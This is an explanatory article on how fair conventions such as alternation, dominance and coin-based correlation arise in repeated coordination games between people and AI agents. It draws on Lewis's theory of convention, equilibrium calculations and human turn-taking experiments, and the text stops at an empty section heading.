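# Fair conventions between people and AI agents in repeated coordination games

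## Coordinating when each side prefers a different outcome

Two friends eat dinner together every Friday and have to choose a restaurant each time. One prefers the Italian restaurant and the other prefers the Thai one, but both would rather eat together at their second choice than alone at their first. They may take turns, or they may end up at the Italian restaurant every week because the friend who prefers Thai food gave way in the first few weeks and neither has raised the question since.

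Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, treats such cases as coordination games with a partial conflict of interest. An AI agent (a program that chooses its own actions) can face the same problem when it shares a calendar or a stretch of road with a person. Researchers have mostly used two small games to test whether these agents arrive at fair patterns and then keep to them.

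### The two games

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa introduced the Battle of the Sexes in 1957. A couple wants to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. The payoffs below come from Akata, Schulz and colleagues' *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), which tested AI systems that produce text. Each cell lists player A's payoff first and player B's second.

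| | B chooses football | B chooses ballet |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses football | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| A chooses ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Some authors prefer a name without the dated story. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI agents built on language models, calls the game Bach or Stravinsky.

In *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, Hawkins and Goldstone (2016) devised a variation they named the Battle of the Exes. Two former partners take their coffee breaks at the same time in a town with a good coffee shop and a worse one. If they run into each other, neither enjoys the break. In the higher-stakes version of the experiment, the better option paid 4 cents, the worse one paid 1 cent, and a collision paid nothing.

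| | B goes to the better shop | B goes to the worse shop |
|---|---|---|
| A goes to the better shop | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| A goes to the worse shop | 1, 4 | 0, 0 |

*The Coordination Gap* (2026), a paper on measuring turn-taking, describes this as the Battle of the Sexes with inverted incentives, since the players must now avoid each other. Relabeling the choices gives the two games the same structure. Suppose each player chooses between "A gets the good coffee" and "B gets the good coffee", then walks to whichever shop that implies. They coordinate if they choose the same sentence and collide otherwise, so they again succeed by matching, as in the Battle of the Sexes. The philosopher David Lewis argued more generally in *Convention* (1969) that whether two people count as doing the same thing depends on how one describes their actions. *Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement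 learners* (2019) accordingly treats the two games as equivalent when both players commit in advance. They are no longer equivalent in a real-time version that Hawkins and Goldstone also ran, where each player could see the other coming and turn away.

The games differ in the share that goes to the party that gives way. In a successful round of the Battle of the Sexes, that party gets 7 of the 17 points, about 41 percent. In the Battle of the Exes, it gets 1 cent of 5, or 20 percent.

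### Rounds and equilibria

A single round of either game is called the stage game. In a repeated game, the stage game is played over and over, usually by the same two parties, who can base their choices on earlier rounds. Akata and colleagues' players played ten rounds and knew the number in advance. A strategy is a complete rule for choosing, and in a repeated game it can be as simple as "football in odd rounds, ballet in even ones".

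A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. In Lewis's words, "No one regrets his choice after he learns how the others chose." When both go to football, B earns 7 and would earn 0 by switching to the ballet, so B stays, even though B would prefer that both go to the ballet. Both going to the ballet is an equilibrium for the same reason. In a third equilibrium, which uses mixed strategies, each player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. This treats the players equally, but they go to different events so often that each earns less on average than a player who always gives way.

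So no equilibrium of the stage game is both fair and efficient, and the same holds for the Battle of the Exes. Repeating the game makes outcomes that are both fair and efficient possible.

### How these games differ from their neighbours

The Prisoner's Dilemma, the most familiar game about cooperation, poses a different problem. In Akata and colleagues' version, two players who cooperate earn 8 each, and two who defect earn 5 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 10 and the cooperator earns nothing. A player therefore earns more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 10 instead of 8 if the other cooperates and 5 instead of 0 if the other defects. If both players follow that reasoning, each earns 5 instead of the 8 they would have earned by both cooperating.

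In the Battle of the Sexes, neither player has a choice that is best whatever the other does. A should go to the ballet if B does, and to football if B does. Each player's choice therefore depends on what they expect the other to do, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma the temptation to defect drives the choice. Lewis captured this difference with the idea of a coordination equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody would have been better off if any one player, themselves or someone else, had acted differently. Both players going to football is a coordination equilibrium, because both would be worse off if either went elsewhere. Mutual defection is not, because each player would have been better off if the other had cooperated.

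The two games also differ in whether a single round can be both fair and efficient. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it can, because mutual cooperation gives each player 8. If the players instead took turns exploiting each other for ten rounds, each would earn 50, no more than if both had always defected and less than the 80 they would earn by always cooperating. In the Battle of the Sexes, every successful round favours one player, so a pair that always coordinates can be fair only across rounds. Success in the Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore weak evidence that an agent will share well in the Battle of the Sexes.

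In games of common interest, the parties want the same thing. Two drivers approaching each other both want to avoid a crash, and neither cares whether the rule is to keep left or to keep right. They can still fail, since each has to guess what the other will do, but no rule can be unfair to either of them, because every outcome gives both the same payoff. An agent could therefore play such games well without showing whether it shares. Lewis, following the economist Thomas Schelling, placed games on a spectrum from pure conflict to pure coordination. The Battle of the Sexes and the Battle of the Exes both lie between the ends.

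### Lewis's account of convention

Lewis wanted to explain how people can have conventions without having agreed on them. One of his examples comes from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Residents came to follow a rule that the original caller rang back while the other person waited. Each followed it because each expected the other to. A rule that the person called should ring back, or the older of the two, would have worked just as well.

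In Lewis's first definition, a regularity in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone prefers to conform if the others do. The situation must be a coordination problem with at least two workable solutions. His later version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, adds that all of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Philosophers have attacked nearly every clause, including common knowledge, but *Convention for One* (2026) still describes the account as arguably the received view. For two parties, a convention is essentially a regularity that each follows because it expects the other to, where another regularity would also have worked.

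The last clause expresses the idea that conventions are arbitrary, which is harder to maintain when preferences conflict. In his foreword to Lewis's book, W. V. Quine called "a certain indifference" the keynote of conventionality. The Oberlin residents had something like that indifference, since they cared little who rang back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the telephone problem in which whoever rings back pays for the call, so each party prefers to wait. "The original caller rings back" still solves the problem, and so does the opposite rule, but someone who places most of the calls has good reason to care which rule prevails.

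Lewis allowed players to prefer some solutions to others, provided each solution is good enough that everyone is ready to play his part if the others do. But he confined his theory to situations in which "coincidence of interest predominates". His rough test is that the gap between the two players' payoffs within a cell should be small compared with some of the gaps between cells. In his example of two people who want to meet but favour different places, the largest gap within a cell is 0.5 and the largest between cells is 1.5, a ratio of 1 to 3. The Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 10 and 7 has a slightly lower ratio, 3 to 10. The ratio in the Battle of the Exes is 3 to 4, which is hard to call small on any reading. That game is also hard to reconcile with a clause in Lewis's fuller definition requiring everyone to have approximately the same preferences over all possible combinations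 of actions.

Many of Lewis's successors have dropped the limit and routinely study conventions under partial conflict of interest. On their view, a pattern that always favours A is also a convention. It is arbitrary because history could have produced the opposite pattern, though the disadvantaged party may still mind which one prevails. This reading seems more useful for repeated games between people and machines, but it gives up the idea that nobody minds a convention.

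Conflict also raises the trust that a convention needs to get started. Lewis measured how hard a solution is to reach by how confident each party must be that the other will play its part. In a common-interest game with two equally good options, each party needs to be only more than 50 percent sure. In a single round of the Battle of the Sexes, B should go to football only if B is more than 59 percent sure that A will be there. In the Battle of the Exes, B should settle for the worse shop only if B is more than 80 percent sure that A is heading for the better one.

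Past rounds give each side confidence about what the other will do, but Lewis noticed that a precedent is often ambiguous. Suppose I rang you yesterday, the line failed, and I rang back. If you ring me today and the line fails again, "do as we did before" could mean that I ring back or that you do, as the original caller. A first round in which A got its preferred outcome is ambiguous in the same way. B may read it as the start of a rule that A gets its preference, or as A's turn, with B's to follow.

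### Three candidate conventions

Three patterns would let a pair coordinate in every round. In the table, each letter stands for the player who got the better outcome in that round, and the totals use the payoffs of 10 and 7.

| Convention | Ten rounds | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation | A B A B A B A B A B | 85 | 85 |
| Dominance | A A A A A A A A A A | 100 | 70 |
| Correlated (one possible run) | A B B A A A B A B A | 88 | 82 |

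Under alternation, the parties take turns getting the better outcome. They only need to remember the previous round, and people often settle on this convention. It is also close to arbitrary in Lewis's sense, because over an even number of rounds each side gets the same total payoff whichever side gets the better outcome first. Alternation can also be self-enforcing, depending on how each side would respond to a breach.

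Under a dominance convention, the same party gets the better outcome every time. If A is that party, B would prefer the reverse, but B loses 7 points in any round where B alone stops conforming. The inequality is much greater with the Battle of the Exes payoffs, where ten rounds of dominance pay one party 40 cents and the other 10 cents, while alternation pays each 25 cents.

In a correlated convention, both parties follow a random signal that they can both see. They might toss a coin before each round and go to football on heads and to the ballet on tails. Neither gains by ignoring the coin if the other follows it, and each can expect 8.5 points a round. Traffic lights work similarly. Hawkins and Goldstone describe a version without a coin, in which the two coffee shops are carts that swap places at random from day to day. If each person always walks to the same spot, both get the good coffee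 equally often on average. Individual runs can still be unequal. Ten fair tosses split five and five only about a quarter of the time, and the run in the table left A six points ahead.

### Coordinating, sharing and keeping to a pattern

All three conventions earn the pair 170 points, the maximum for ten rounds, so total earnings do not distinguish them. If a study reports only how often a pair coordinates, readers cannot tell whether the players took turns or one dominated completely. Hawkins and Goldstone treated efficiency, fairness and stability as separate questions, a distinction they borrowed from the game theorist Ken Binmore.

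Efficiency measures how well a pair coordinates. It is the pair's total earnings as a share of the most it could have earned. The fairness ratio measures how evenly the two players share the better outcomes. It is calculated by counting how many each player won and dividing the smaller number by the larger. The ratio is 1 for the alternating pair, 0 for the pair with a dominant player and 4/6, or about 0.67, for the pair with the coin. A pair can have a high ratio and still earn little. Two players who clash in six rounds and each win two of the other four have a ratio of 1, but they each earn only 34 points, less than half of what the losing player earns under dominance. The ratio is undefined for players who never coordinate, because both numbers are zero.

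Hawkins and Goldstone measured stability, or how well a pair keeps to its pattern, by how predictable each round's outcome is from the rounds before it. Predictability depends on what the researcher records. A pair that follows the coffee carts looks erratic in a record of who got the good coffee but perfectly regular in a record of who walked where, so Hawkins and Goldstone scored every pair both ways and kept the more stable result. Because their measure describes the pair as a whole, it can't show whether steady alternation comes from two parties who both keep to the rule or from one who accommodates whatever the other does. Researchers can test how one party responds to alternation by pairing it with a program scripted to alternate, as Akata and colleagues did with their language models.

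## Why turn-taking is stable but not inevitable

Alternation can be stable without any threat of punishment. Suppose A and B have settled on football in odd rounds and ballet in even ones, and each expects the other to follow the schedule whatever happens. Each scheduled outcome is an equilibrium of the stage game, because a player who deviates alone gets 0 for that round. Deviating gains nothing later either, because the other player will keep to the schedule regardless. Alternation is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

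The argument works for any number of rounds, and for impatient players as well as patient ones. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is more fragile, because it lasts only while players expect defecting now to reduce their later payoffs. If both know which round is the last, they have nothing to lose by defecting in it, so they also have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the first. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, discusses this unravelling as the chainstore paradox. Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012) note in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games* that it doesn't occur in games like the Battle of the Sexes, since even the final round of the schedule is an equilibrium by itself.

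Turn-taking can lose this property if the payoffs from a collision change. In the Battle of the Sexes and the Battle of the Exes, a player who tries to take the better option out of turn gets nothing. *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems* (Lau and Mui, 2005) discusses a game in which two fishermen choose between a good spot and a bad one, and split the catch if they pick the same spot. If the good spot is worth 10 and the bad one 3, a fisherman whose turn it is at the bad spot earns 3 by staying there and 5 by moving to the good one. Turn-taking then survives only if he is patient enough to care about losing his future turns at the good spot.

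Dominance is stable for the same reason as alternation. If A always gets its favourite, B would earn more by taking turns but can't bring that about by going to the ballet alone. Any fixed schedule that assigns each round to one player or the other is an equilibrium. There are 1,024 such schedules for ten rounds, and each earns the pair the maximum of 170 points. Only two alternate strictly, though 252 give each player its favourite in five rounds. Hawkins and Goldstone single out alternation and the correlated convention as the fair and efficient equilibria of the repeated game, but five rounds for A followed by five for B would score just as well on their measures of fairness and efficiency. Self-interest gives each player a reason to follow whichever schedule the other follows, but it gives the pair no reason to adopt one schedule over another.

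### Playing without a convention

The mixed equilibrium shows how badly a pair can do without a schedule. Its probabilities must leave each player indifferent between the two options, because a player with a better option would take it every time.

Let q be the probability that B insists on the ballet. If A goes to the football, it earns 10 whenever B gives way, an average of 10(1 − q). If A goes to the ballet, it earns 7 whenever B insists, an average of 7q. These averages are equal when q is 10/17, or about 59 percent. The same calculation for B shows that A must insist on the football with the same probability. A and B end up together only when exactly one of them insists, which has probability 2 × 10/17 × 7/17, or about 48 percent. Each earns an average of 7 × 10/17, or about 4.1 points a round.

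For the Battle of the Exes, the condition is 4(1 − q) = q, so each player goes to the better shop with probability q = 0.8. They collide 68 percent of the time and each earn an average of 0.8 cents a round.

| | Battle of the Sexes (10, 7) | Battle of the Exes (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each player insists | 59% | 80% |
| Rounds in which they coordinate | 48% | 32% |
| Average earnings in the mixed equilibrium | 4.1 | 0.8 |
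| Average earnings of the losing party under dominance | 7 | 1 |
| Average earnings under alternation | 8.5 | 2.5 |

If the better outcome pays h and the worse one l, each player insists on its preferred outcome with probability h/(h + l) and earns hl/(h + l) on average. That is always less than l, which helps explain why the losing side might put up with dominance.

Lau and Mui call the ratio of h to l the degree of conflict. At a ratio of 4, as in the Battle of the Exes, the mixed equilibrium gives each player 32 percent of what perfect sharing would. At a ratio of 10, it gives less than 17 percent. If both players tossed a fair coin to decide whether to insist, they would coordinate half the time, more often than in the mixed equilibrium at either ratio. But this is not an equilibrium, because if B insists only half the time, A does better by always insisting.

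People who play only once do seem to have trouble coordinating. *Normative conflict and history dependence* cites miscoordination rates as high as 60 percent in one-shot experiments. That is between the 52 and 68 percent derived here, though the experiments used different payoffs.

### The arithmetic of stubbornness

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy if the other's stays the same. But partners who meet repeatedly can both change their strategies, so a player who expects the other to give in may gain by refusing to take turns.

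Suppose A and B have been alternating and m of B's turns remain. A starts going to the football on B's turns as well. B resists by going to the ballet for k of those turns and then gives in for good. Both still go to the football on A's turns. On each of the k disputed turns, A gets 0 instead of the 7 it would have got by yielding, so it loses 7k in total. On each of the other m − k turns, A gets 10 instead of 7, a total gain of 3(m − k). A therefore does better by insisting if 3(m − k) is greater than 7k, that is, if k is less than 0.3m.

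With ten of B's turns left, A comes out 10 points ahead if B resists twice, breaks even if B resists three times, and loses 10 points if B resists four times. In a ten-round game, where B has only five turns, being stubborn leaves A ahead only if B resists at most once.

Insisting is profitable if k/m is below a limit set by the payoffs, 1 − l/h. The limit is 0.75 in the Battle of the Exes, so a stubborn player can profit even if the partner holds out for seven turns out of ten. Because the worse shop pays so little, A gives up only 1 cent per collision, and A gains 3 cents on every turn after B surrenders.

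B can increase A's losses by also refusing to yield on A's turns for as long as the dispute lasts. A then loses 17 points instead of 7 in each disputed pair of rounds, and gains from insisting only if k is below 0.15m. B also loses the 7 points it would have earned on each of A's turns.

B's decision has the same structure as A's. Compared with giving in at once, B loses 7 points on every disputed turn by resisting and gains 3 on every later turn if A backs down first. B should therefore resist if it expects A to back down before 30% of the remaining turns have passed. Each side wants to outlast the other, but would rather give in immediately than resist for a while and then lose. Which convention they settle on depends on who holds out longer, and the payoffs alone do not determine this because they are symmetric.

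The same calculation applies to B if A already dominates and B tries to claim every second round. Whoever wants to change the existing pattern has to start the dispute, which is worthwhile only if they expect the other side to give in fairly soon. In the Battle of the Sexes, once B has three or fewer turns left, a single refusal by A makes a challenge unprofitable, so the pattern in place by then will probably stay.

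A reputation for never yielding affects who gives in, because each side's best choice depends on how long it expects the other to last. If B is certain that A will never yield, B should give in at once, and A collects 3 extra points on each of B's turns. Giving in can also be B's best choice when it is less than certain. Suppose B thinks that A will either never yield or yield after one refusal. With ten turns left, B should give in at once only if it is more than 74 percent sure that A will never yield. With five turns left, the threshold is 42 percent.

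A reputation for never yielding helps a player only if the partner knows about it and does not have one too, because two players who never yield earn nothing. An AI agent could acquire such a reputation just by behaving consistently, and the language model GPT-4 often kept choosing its preferred option in Akata and colleagues' tests. Whether this helps the agent depends on who the partner is and how soon the partner notices.

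### Getting started without talking

Two players who want to alternate still have to settle who gets the first good turn. If they can't talk and nothing distinguishes them, any reason for A to get it applies equally to B, so they need some event to break the symmetry.

*Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) shows how players with identical preferences can learn to coordinate. They choose at random until they happen to coordinate, then use that success as a precedent. The theory also covers players who have no shared labels for their options, so that neither can propose "the one on the left". With three options, if the first round fails, each player rules out its own first choice and the option that would have matched its partner's. The remaining option is the same for both, so they are sure to coordinate by the second round.

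With two options the precedent is ambiguous, much as Lewis found with the telephone calls. Haller and Crawford allowed players to follow a first success by either repeating it or alternating between it and the other solution. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, object that this leaves the players with another coordination problem, because they now have to agree on how to read the precedent. If one repeats and the other alternates, they fail in the next round. Playing more rounds does not resolve the ambiguity by logic alone, because any finite record fits many continuations. Goyal and Janssen conclude that players need an existing convention before they can learn a new one.

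A two-round game shows how much the ambiguity hurts coordination. Players coordinate in the second round with probability 3/4 if they interpret a first success the same way, but only 1/4 if they interpret it differently. Players who picked an interpretation at random would average 1/2, the same as if they ignored the first round.

In *Breaking the Symmetry* (1997), Bhaskar argues that a little conflict of interest solves this problem. Repeating and alternating are equally good when neither player cares which solution they reach. When players do care, the convention they expect affects how they play the opening round. If they expect the first success to set a permanent pattern, which Bhaskar calls the "bourgeois" convention, winning it matters a great deal, so both insist on the solution they prefer. If they expect to alternate, the loser of the first round gets the next good turn, so players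 lose little by yielding.

The difference is large in the Battle of the Exes. Suppose a pair plays two rounds, and plays the mixed equilibrium in the second if they fail to coordinate in the first. If both expect dominance after a success, each goes to the better shop 86 percent of the time in the first round, so they coordinate only 24 percent of the time and earn an average of 1.8 cents each over the two rounds. If both expect alternation, a first-round success will bring each of them 5 cents over the two rounds, whoever gets the better shop first. Each can then choose either shop with equal probability, so they coordinate half the time in the first round and earn an average of 2.9 cents each.

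This gives purely selfish players a reason to prefer alternation, but only before they know who will win the first round. Once A has won it, both conventions are efficient from then on, and dominance gives A a higher payoff. Bhaskar's argument therefore works only if the players already expect alternation when they begin. It also rules out fewer conventions in long games. If the game repeats endlessly and the players are patient enough, many different sharing schemes remove the conflict entirely, so the theory no longer selects just one.

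Lau and Mui turned the idea into a complete strategy for a game with no fixed end. It has four steps.

1. Each player chooses at random between insisting and giving way.
2. If both insist or both give way, they choose at random again.
3. The first time that one insists and the other gives way, alternation begins. From then on, each does what the other did in the previous round, so whoever has just insisted now gives way.
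4. If anyone breaks the pattern, both return to the mixed equilibrium of the stage game for good.

The strategy is an equilibrium however patient the players are. It does not require harsh punishment. The players could instead respond to a breach by restarting the alternation with the offender on its bad turn, which lowers the offender's payoff without wasting any rounds.

The strategy's payoff depends on the discount factor, the value of a point in the next round relative to a point now. At a payoff ratio of 4 and a discount factor of 0.9, each player insists 58 percent of the time during the opening, compared with 80 percent in the one-shot game. The pair takes about two rounds on average to break the symmetry, and each player gets 90 percent of what perfect sharing from the start would have given. Players do worse with longer turns. If each kept the better outcome for five rounds at a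 time, going first would matter more, so both would insist more often. As turns grow longer, the pattern approaches dominance. *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry* (Lau and Mui, 2011) extended the strategy to other games, including chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve.

These theories assume players who can work out an equilibrium. Vanderschraaf and Skyrms (2003), in *Learning to Take Turns*, started instead from fictitious play, a simple learning rule in which each player counts how often the partner has chosen each option and picks the best reply to those frequencies. The plain rule cannot detect alternation. If B strictly alternates, A counts football half the time and ballet half the time, and treats B's next choice as a coin toss. A then expects an average of 5 points from football and 3.5 from ballet,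 so A goes to the football every time. This earns A an average of 5 points a round, while following B's alternation would earn 8.5.

Vanderschraaf and Skyrms extended the rule so that it could recognise patterns, and showed that players using it can spontaneously come to take turns. The players don't need a view about fairness, but they do need to track the order of moves as well as their frequency. A learner that can pick up alternation could presumably pick up dominance too, if the early rounds happened to favour one player.

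### Fairness as a focal point

People can also choose among equilibria by looking for what Schelling called a focal point, a solution that stands out so that each person expects the other to pick it. When Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York without being able to communicate, the most common answer was noon at Grand Central Station. That place and time are no better in themselves than others, but people think of them and expect others to do the same.

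Alternation may stand out in this way because it is fair. Luce and Raiffa suspected in 1957 that "after some preliminary jockeying, the players would settle on a pattern of alternation". In another of Schelling's informal trials, two people each claimed a share of $100 and got what they had claimed only if the claims added up to no more than $100. Of the 40 people asked, 36 claimed exactly $50. An equal split may be focal because it is fair, because half is a simple number, or because no other division treats the two claimants identically, and the trial does not distinguish between these explanations.

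Kuzmics and colleagues tried to explain why alternation is attractive without assuming that people care about fairness. They assumed instead that people in identical positions look for the most efficient way to play. As in Bhaskar's argument, this favours equal payoffs, because unequal payoffs make both sides fight harder at the start for the larger one. Many schedules give equal or nearly equal payoffs, however, so they considered two further criteria for choosing among them.

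One criterion was to make the payoffs as equal as possible. Strict alternation slightly favours whoever goes first if early rounds are worth more than late ones. A pair can reduce that advantage by always giving the next good round to whoever is behind. For very patient players, this leads to the Thue–Morse sequence, which begins A B B A B A A B. The other criterion was simplicity, measured by how many internal states a machine would need to follow the rule. Alternation needs three states, one for the random opening and one for each kind of turn, but no finite number of states is enough to produce the Thue–Morse sequence.

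In experiments by Kuzmics and colleagues with Caltech undergraduates, 81 percent of pairs alternated perfectly until the end after their first success. In one session, early rounds were worth more and players saw the running difference in their earnings, which should have made it easy to favour whoever was behind. Still, 74 percent of pairs in that session alternated perfectly. Players evidently cared about sharing to some extent, or expected their partners to, since repeating the first success would have been even simpler. But they kept to a simple rule that achieved most of the possible equality and did not pursue the rest.

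Groups of three are a harder test because there is more than one way to rotate three roles. When players could see only their own payoffs, just 3 percent of groups kept up a perfect rotation or a similar equal pattern, compared with 30 percent when they could also see what the others had chosen. Players who saw only their own payoffs also repeated the same choices more often than players in the other sessions, which left one player with the best payoff and another with the worst. If fairness were focal by itself, it should have stood out equally in both versions. Fairness seems to guide play only when people can find a fair pattern that is easy to follow and can see whether the others are following it.

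The efficiency argument for alternation also depends on the players being indistinguishable. Kuzmics and colleagues point out that if everyone knows one player is a man and the other a woman, a rule can assign them different roles from the first round. A person and an AI agent may be just as easy to tell apart. They could avoid the opening contest by following a rule that always gives the better outcome to the person, or one that always gives it to the agent. Either rule would be as efficient as alternation, so any reason to take turns would have to be something other than efficiency.

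## How pairs of people come to take turns

Dominance is as stable as alternation in theory, so experiments are needed to find out how often people arrive at each. Hawkins and Goldstone recruited 568 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had them play the Battle of the Exes repeatedly in 284 pairs. After some players dropped out or stopped responding, 223 pairs remained for the main comparisons.

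Each player steered a triangle across a screen towards one of two circles, one worth more than the other. In each round, the better circle appeared at random at the top or the bottom. If one player reached a circle while the other was right beside it, neither earned anything. Otherwise the first to arrive earned that circle's value, and the other player automatically received the remaining circle's value.

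In the simultaneous version, both players secretly chose a circle at the start of the round and could not change course. In the real-time version, they could see each other moving and could change direction at any point during the roughly eight-second trip. Hawkins and Goldstone also varied the stakes, meaning the gap between the two payoffs. The better circle paid 2 cents at low stakes and 4 cents at high stakes, while the worse one always paid 1 cent. Pairs played 60 rounds at low stakes and 50 at high stakes, which brought the possible total earnings at the two levels closer together.

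### Measuring what a pair does

In this game, a pair earns the same total payoff in every successful round, so efficiency is the share of rounds without a collision. Neither efficiency nor the fairness ratio depends on the order of the rounds, so neither can distinguish steady alternation from irregular sharing.

Stability does depend on the order of outcomes. Hawkins and Goldstone measured it with surprisal, a quantity from information theory. An outcome with probability p has a surprisal of −log₂ p bits, so a certain outcome has 0 bits, the result of a coin toss has 1 bit, and an outcome with a one in four chance has 2 bits. For each pair, they estimated how likely each outcome was given the one before it, then averaged the surprisal over all the rounds. A lower average means a more stable pattern.

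The table shows the three measures for four invented pairs. Each letter stands for the player who got the better outcome, and a dash marks a collision.

| Ten rounds | Efficiency | Fairness ratio | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B A B A B A B A B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A A A A A A A A A A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A A B B A B B A A B | 1 | 1 | 0.98 bits |
| A A – B A B A B A B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.76 bits |

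In the last row, A won five rounds and B won four, which gives a fairness ratio of 4/5. A won the next round after each of B's first three wins, so those rounds were fully predictable and add no surprisal. The round after the only collision also adds none. After A's five wins, B won the next round three times, A won it once, and the two collided once. Each of those three wins by B therefore had a probability of 3/5 and a surprisal of 0.74 bits, while A's repeat win and the collision each had a probability of 1/5 and a surprisal of 2.32 bits. The total is 6.9 bits, an average of 0.76 over the nine rounds after the first. Ten rounds are too few to estimate these probabilities well, so the figures only illustrate the calculation.

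The pair in the third row shared equally and never collided, but an observer could hardly have predicted who would win next, so play can be fair and efficient without following a convention. *The Coordination Gap* proposes measures of fairness that account for the order of wins.

### What changed when players could see each other

| | Real time, high stakes | Real time, low stakes | Simultaneous, high stakes | Simultaneous, low stakes |
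|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 0.84 | 0.84 | about 0.70 | about 0.70 |
| Fairness ratio | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Average surprisal | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Pairs collided in about 16 percent of rounds when they played in real time and in about 30 percent when they chose simultaneously. Even the simultaneous pairs collided much less often than they would have in the mixed equilibrium, where the rate is 68 percent at high stakes and 56 percent at low stakes.

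Real-time play was also fairer at high stakes. At low stakes, the difference between 0.69 and 0.62 was small enough to be chance.

Hawkins and Goldstone found that the fairness ratios were partly bimodal: some pairs shared almost equally and others hardly shared at all. An average ratio of 0.51 therefore does not show that one player in a typical pair won about twice as often as the other. If half the pairs had alternated perfectly and one player had won every time in the other half, the average would have been 0.5, but no pair would have had a ratio close to that. The higher average for real-time play may therefore mean that more pairs shared, rather than that each pair shared a little more evenly.

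The stakes affected how stable a pair's pattern was, but only in real-time play. Of the four groups, high-stakes real-time pairs had the most predictable patterns and low-stakes real-time pairs the least. Yet these two groups were equally efficient and fair on average. The low-stakes pairs seem to have worked out during each round who would give way, much as pedestrians in a crowded market avoid each other without a rule about who steps aside.

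Pairs who chose simultaneously had no such opportunity, and more of them used the correlated convention, in which one player always goes to the top circle and the other to the bottom one. This is easier for the players than alternating, since neither has to remember whose turn it is.

### Early disputes and later conventions

To find out why high stakes made real-time play more regular, Hawkins and Goldstone looked at what happened within each round. When both players headed for the better circle, one often turned away before they collided. The peel-off time is the share of the round that passed before one player turned away. If a player turned away two seconds into an eight-second round, the peel-off time was 0.25. It was 0 if the players headed for different circles from the start, and 1 if neither turned away.

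Peel-off times should fall once a pair has a convention, whether alternation or dominance, because both players then know who will yield.

High-stakes pairs had longer disputes than low-stakes pairs for roughly the first fifth of the rounds, then shorter ones for the rest of the game. Low-stakes pairs' disputes became longer again in the last few rounds.

The early difference fits the theory, because players in the mixed equilibrium insist on the better option more often when it is worth more. Hawkins and Goldstone suggest that costly disputes then gave high-stakes pairs a reason to find a lasting rule, whereas low-stakes pairs had less need of one because they could manage well enough by settling each round separately. They call this social canalization, by analogy with biology, where there is less pressure for a trait to become fixed in an organism's genes if the organism can reliably develop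 it during its lifetime.

This explanation is plausible, but Hawkins and Goldstone varied the stakes between groups, not the amount of early conflict. They did not show that, among pairs facing the same stakes, those who fought hardest at the start ended up with the firmest conventions. High stakes could have produced both the early fights and the later regularity independently.

### Time to discover the pattern

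Before a pair can agree to alternate, someone has to think of the idea or find it by chance. In *How Individuals Learn to Take Turns*, Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues (2005) studied this with a game in which two drivers choose every day between a freeway and a side road.

| | B takes the freeway | B takes the side road |
|---|---|---|
| A takes the freeway | 0, 0 | 300, −100 |
| A takes the side road | −100, 300 | −200, −200 |

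In a single round, the freeway is the better choice whatever the other driver does, so this game is closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma than to the Battle of the Exes. Two drivers who always take the freeway earn nothing. If they take turns on it, each earns an average of 100 points a round, but whoever takes the side road first gives up 100 points without knowing whether the other will later do the same.

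Of 24 pairs who played at least 300 rounds, 17 reached lasting alternation. One pair that Helbing and colleagues present as representative settled into alternation only after about 220 rounds, so it would have counted as a failure in a much shorter experiment.

Most first-time players apparently discovered alternation by chance. It can begin only when both drivers change roads in the same round and in opposite directions. If A changes roads in a fraction r₁ of rounds and B independently does so in a fraction r₂, both change in a fraction r₁r₂ of rounds. Half of those joint changes are in opposite directions, so the expected wait is 2/(r₁r₂) rounds. The average wait is 32 rounds if each driver changes roads in a quarter of rounds, but 160 if one of them does so in only one round in twenty. Helbing and colleagues found that this formula fitted their data well. A single player who rarely changed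 roads could therefore keep a pair from alternating.

Alternation often did not last after the first exchange of turns. Helbing and colleagues fitted a curve to the successful pairs, which showed that about half needed more than seven exchanges before alternation lasted. Players sometimes overlooked an exchange, and sometimes they took the freeway again when it was the other's turn. In one pair with an established alternation, a player stopped alternating for a while to make extra money, and the partner continued. The pair's total earnings stayed high, but their shares became unequal.

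Helbing and colleagues had also given the players a hint that everyone could average 100 points a round with "variable, situation-dependent decisions". The hint made people change roads 75 percent more often than in control experiments. According to the formula, this would cut the expected wait to about a third. Without the hint, fewer than 17 of the 24 pairs would probably have succeeded in the time they had.

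People who have learned to take turns can do so again in a new group. When two pairs who had learned to alternate played a four-person version of the game together, they coordinated quickly every time. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compromise or Alternation?*, found something similar among 96 students at Tsinghua University. The students played a version of the Battle of the Sexes for three paid phases of 20 rounds and changed partners between phases. Pairs were most likely to alternate if both members had done so with earlier partners. In the version with the most unequal payoffs, the average difference between partners' earnings fell from 12.8 tokens in the first phase to 0.6 in the third.

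### What talking adds

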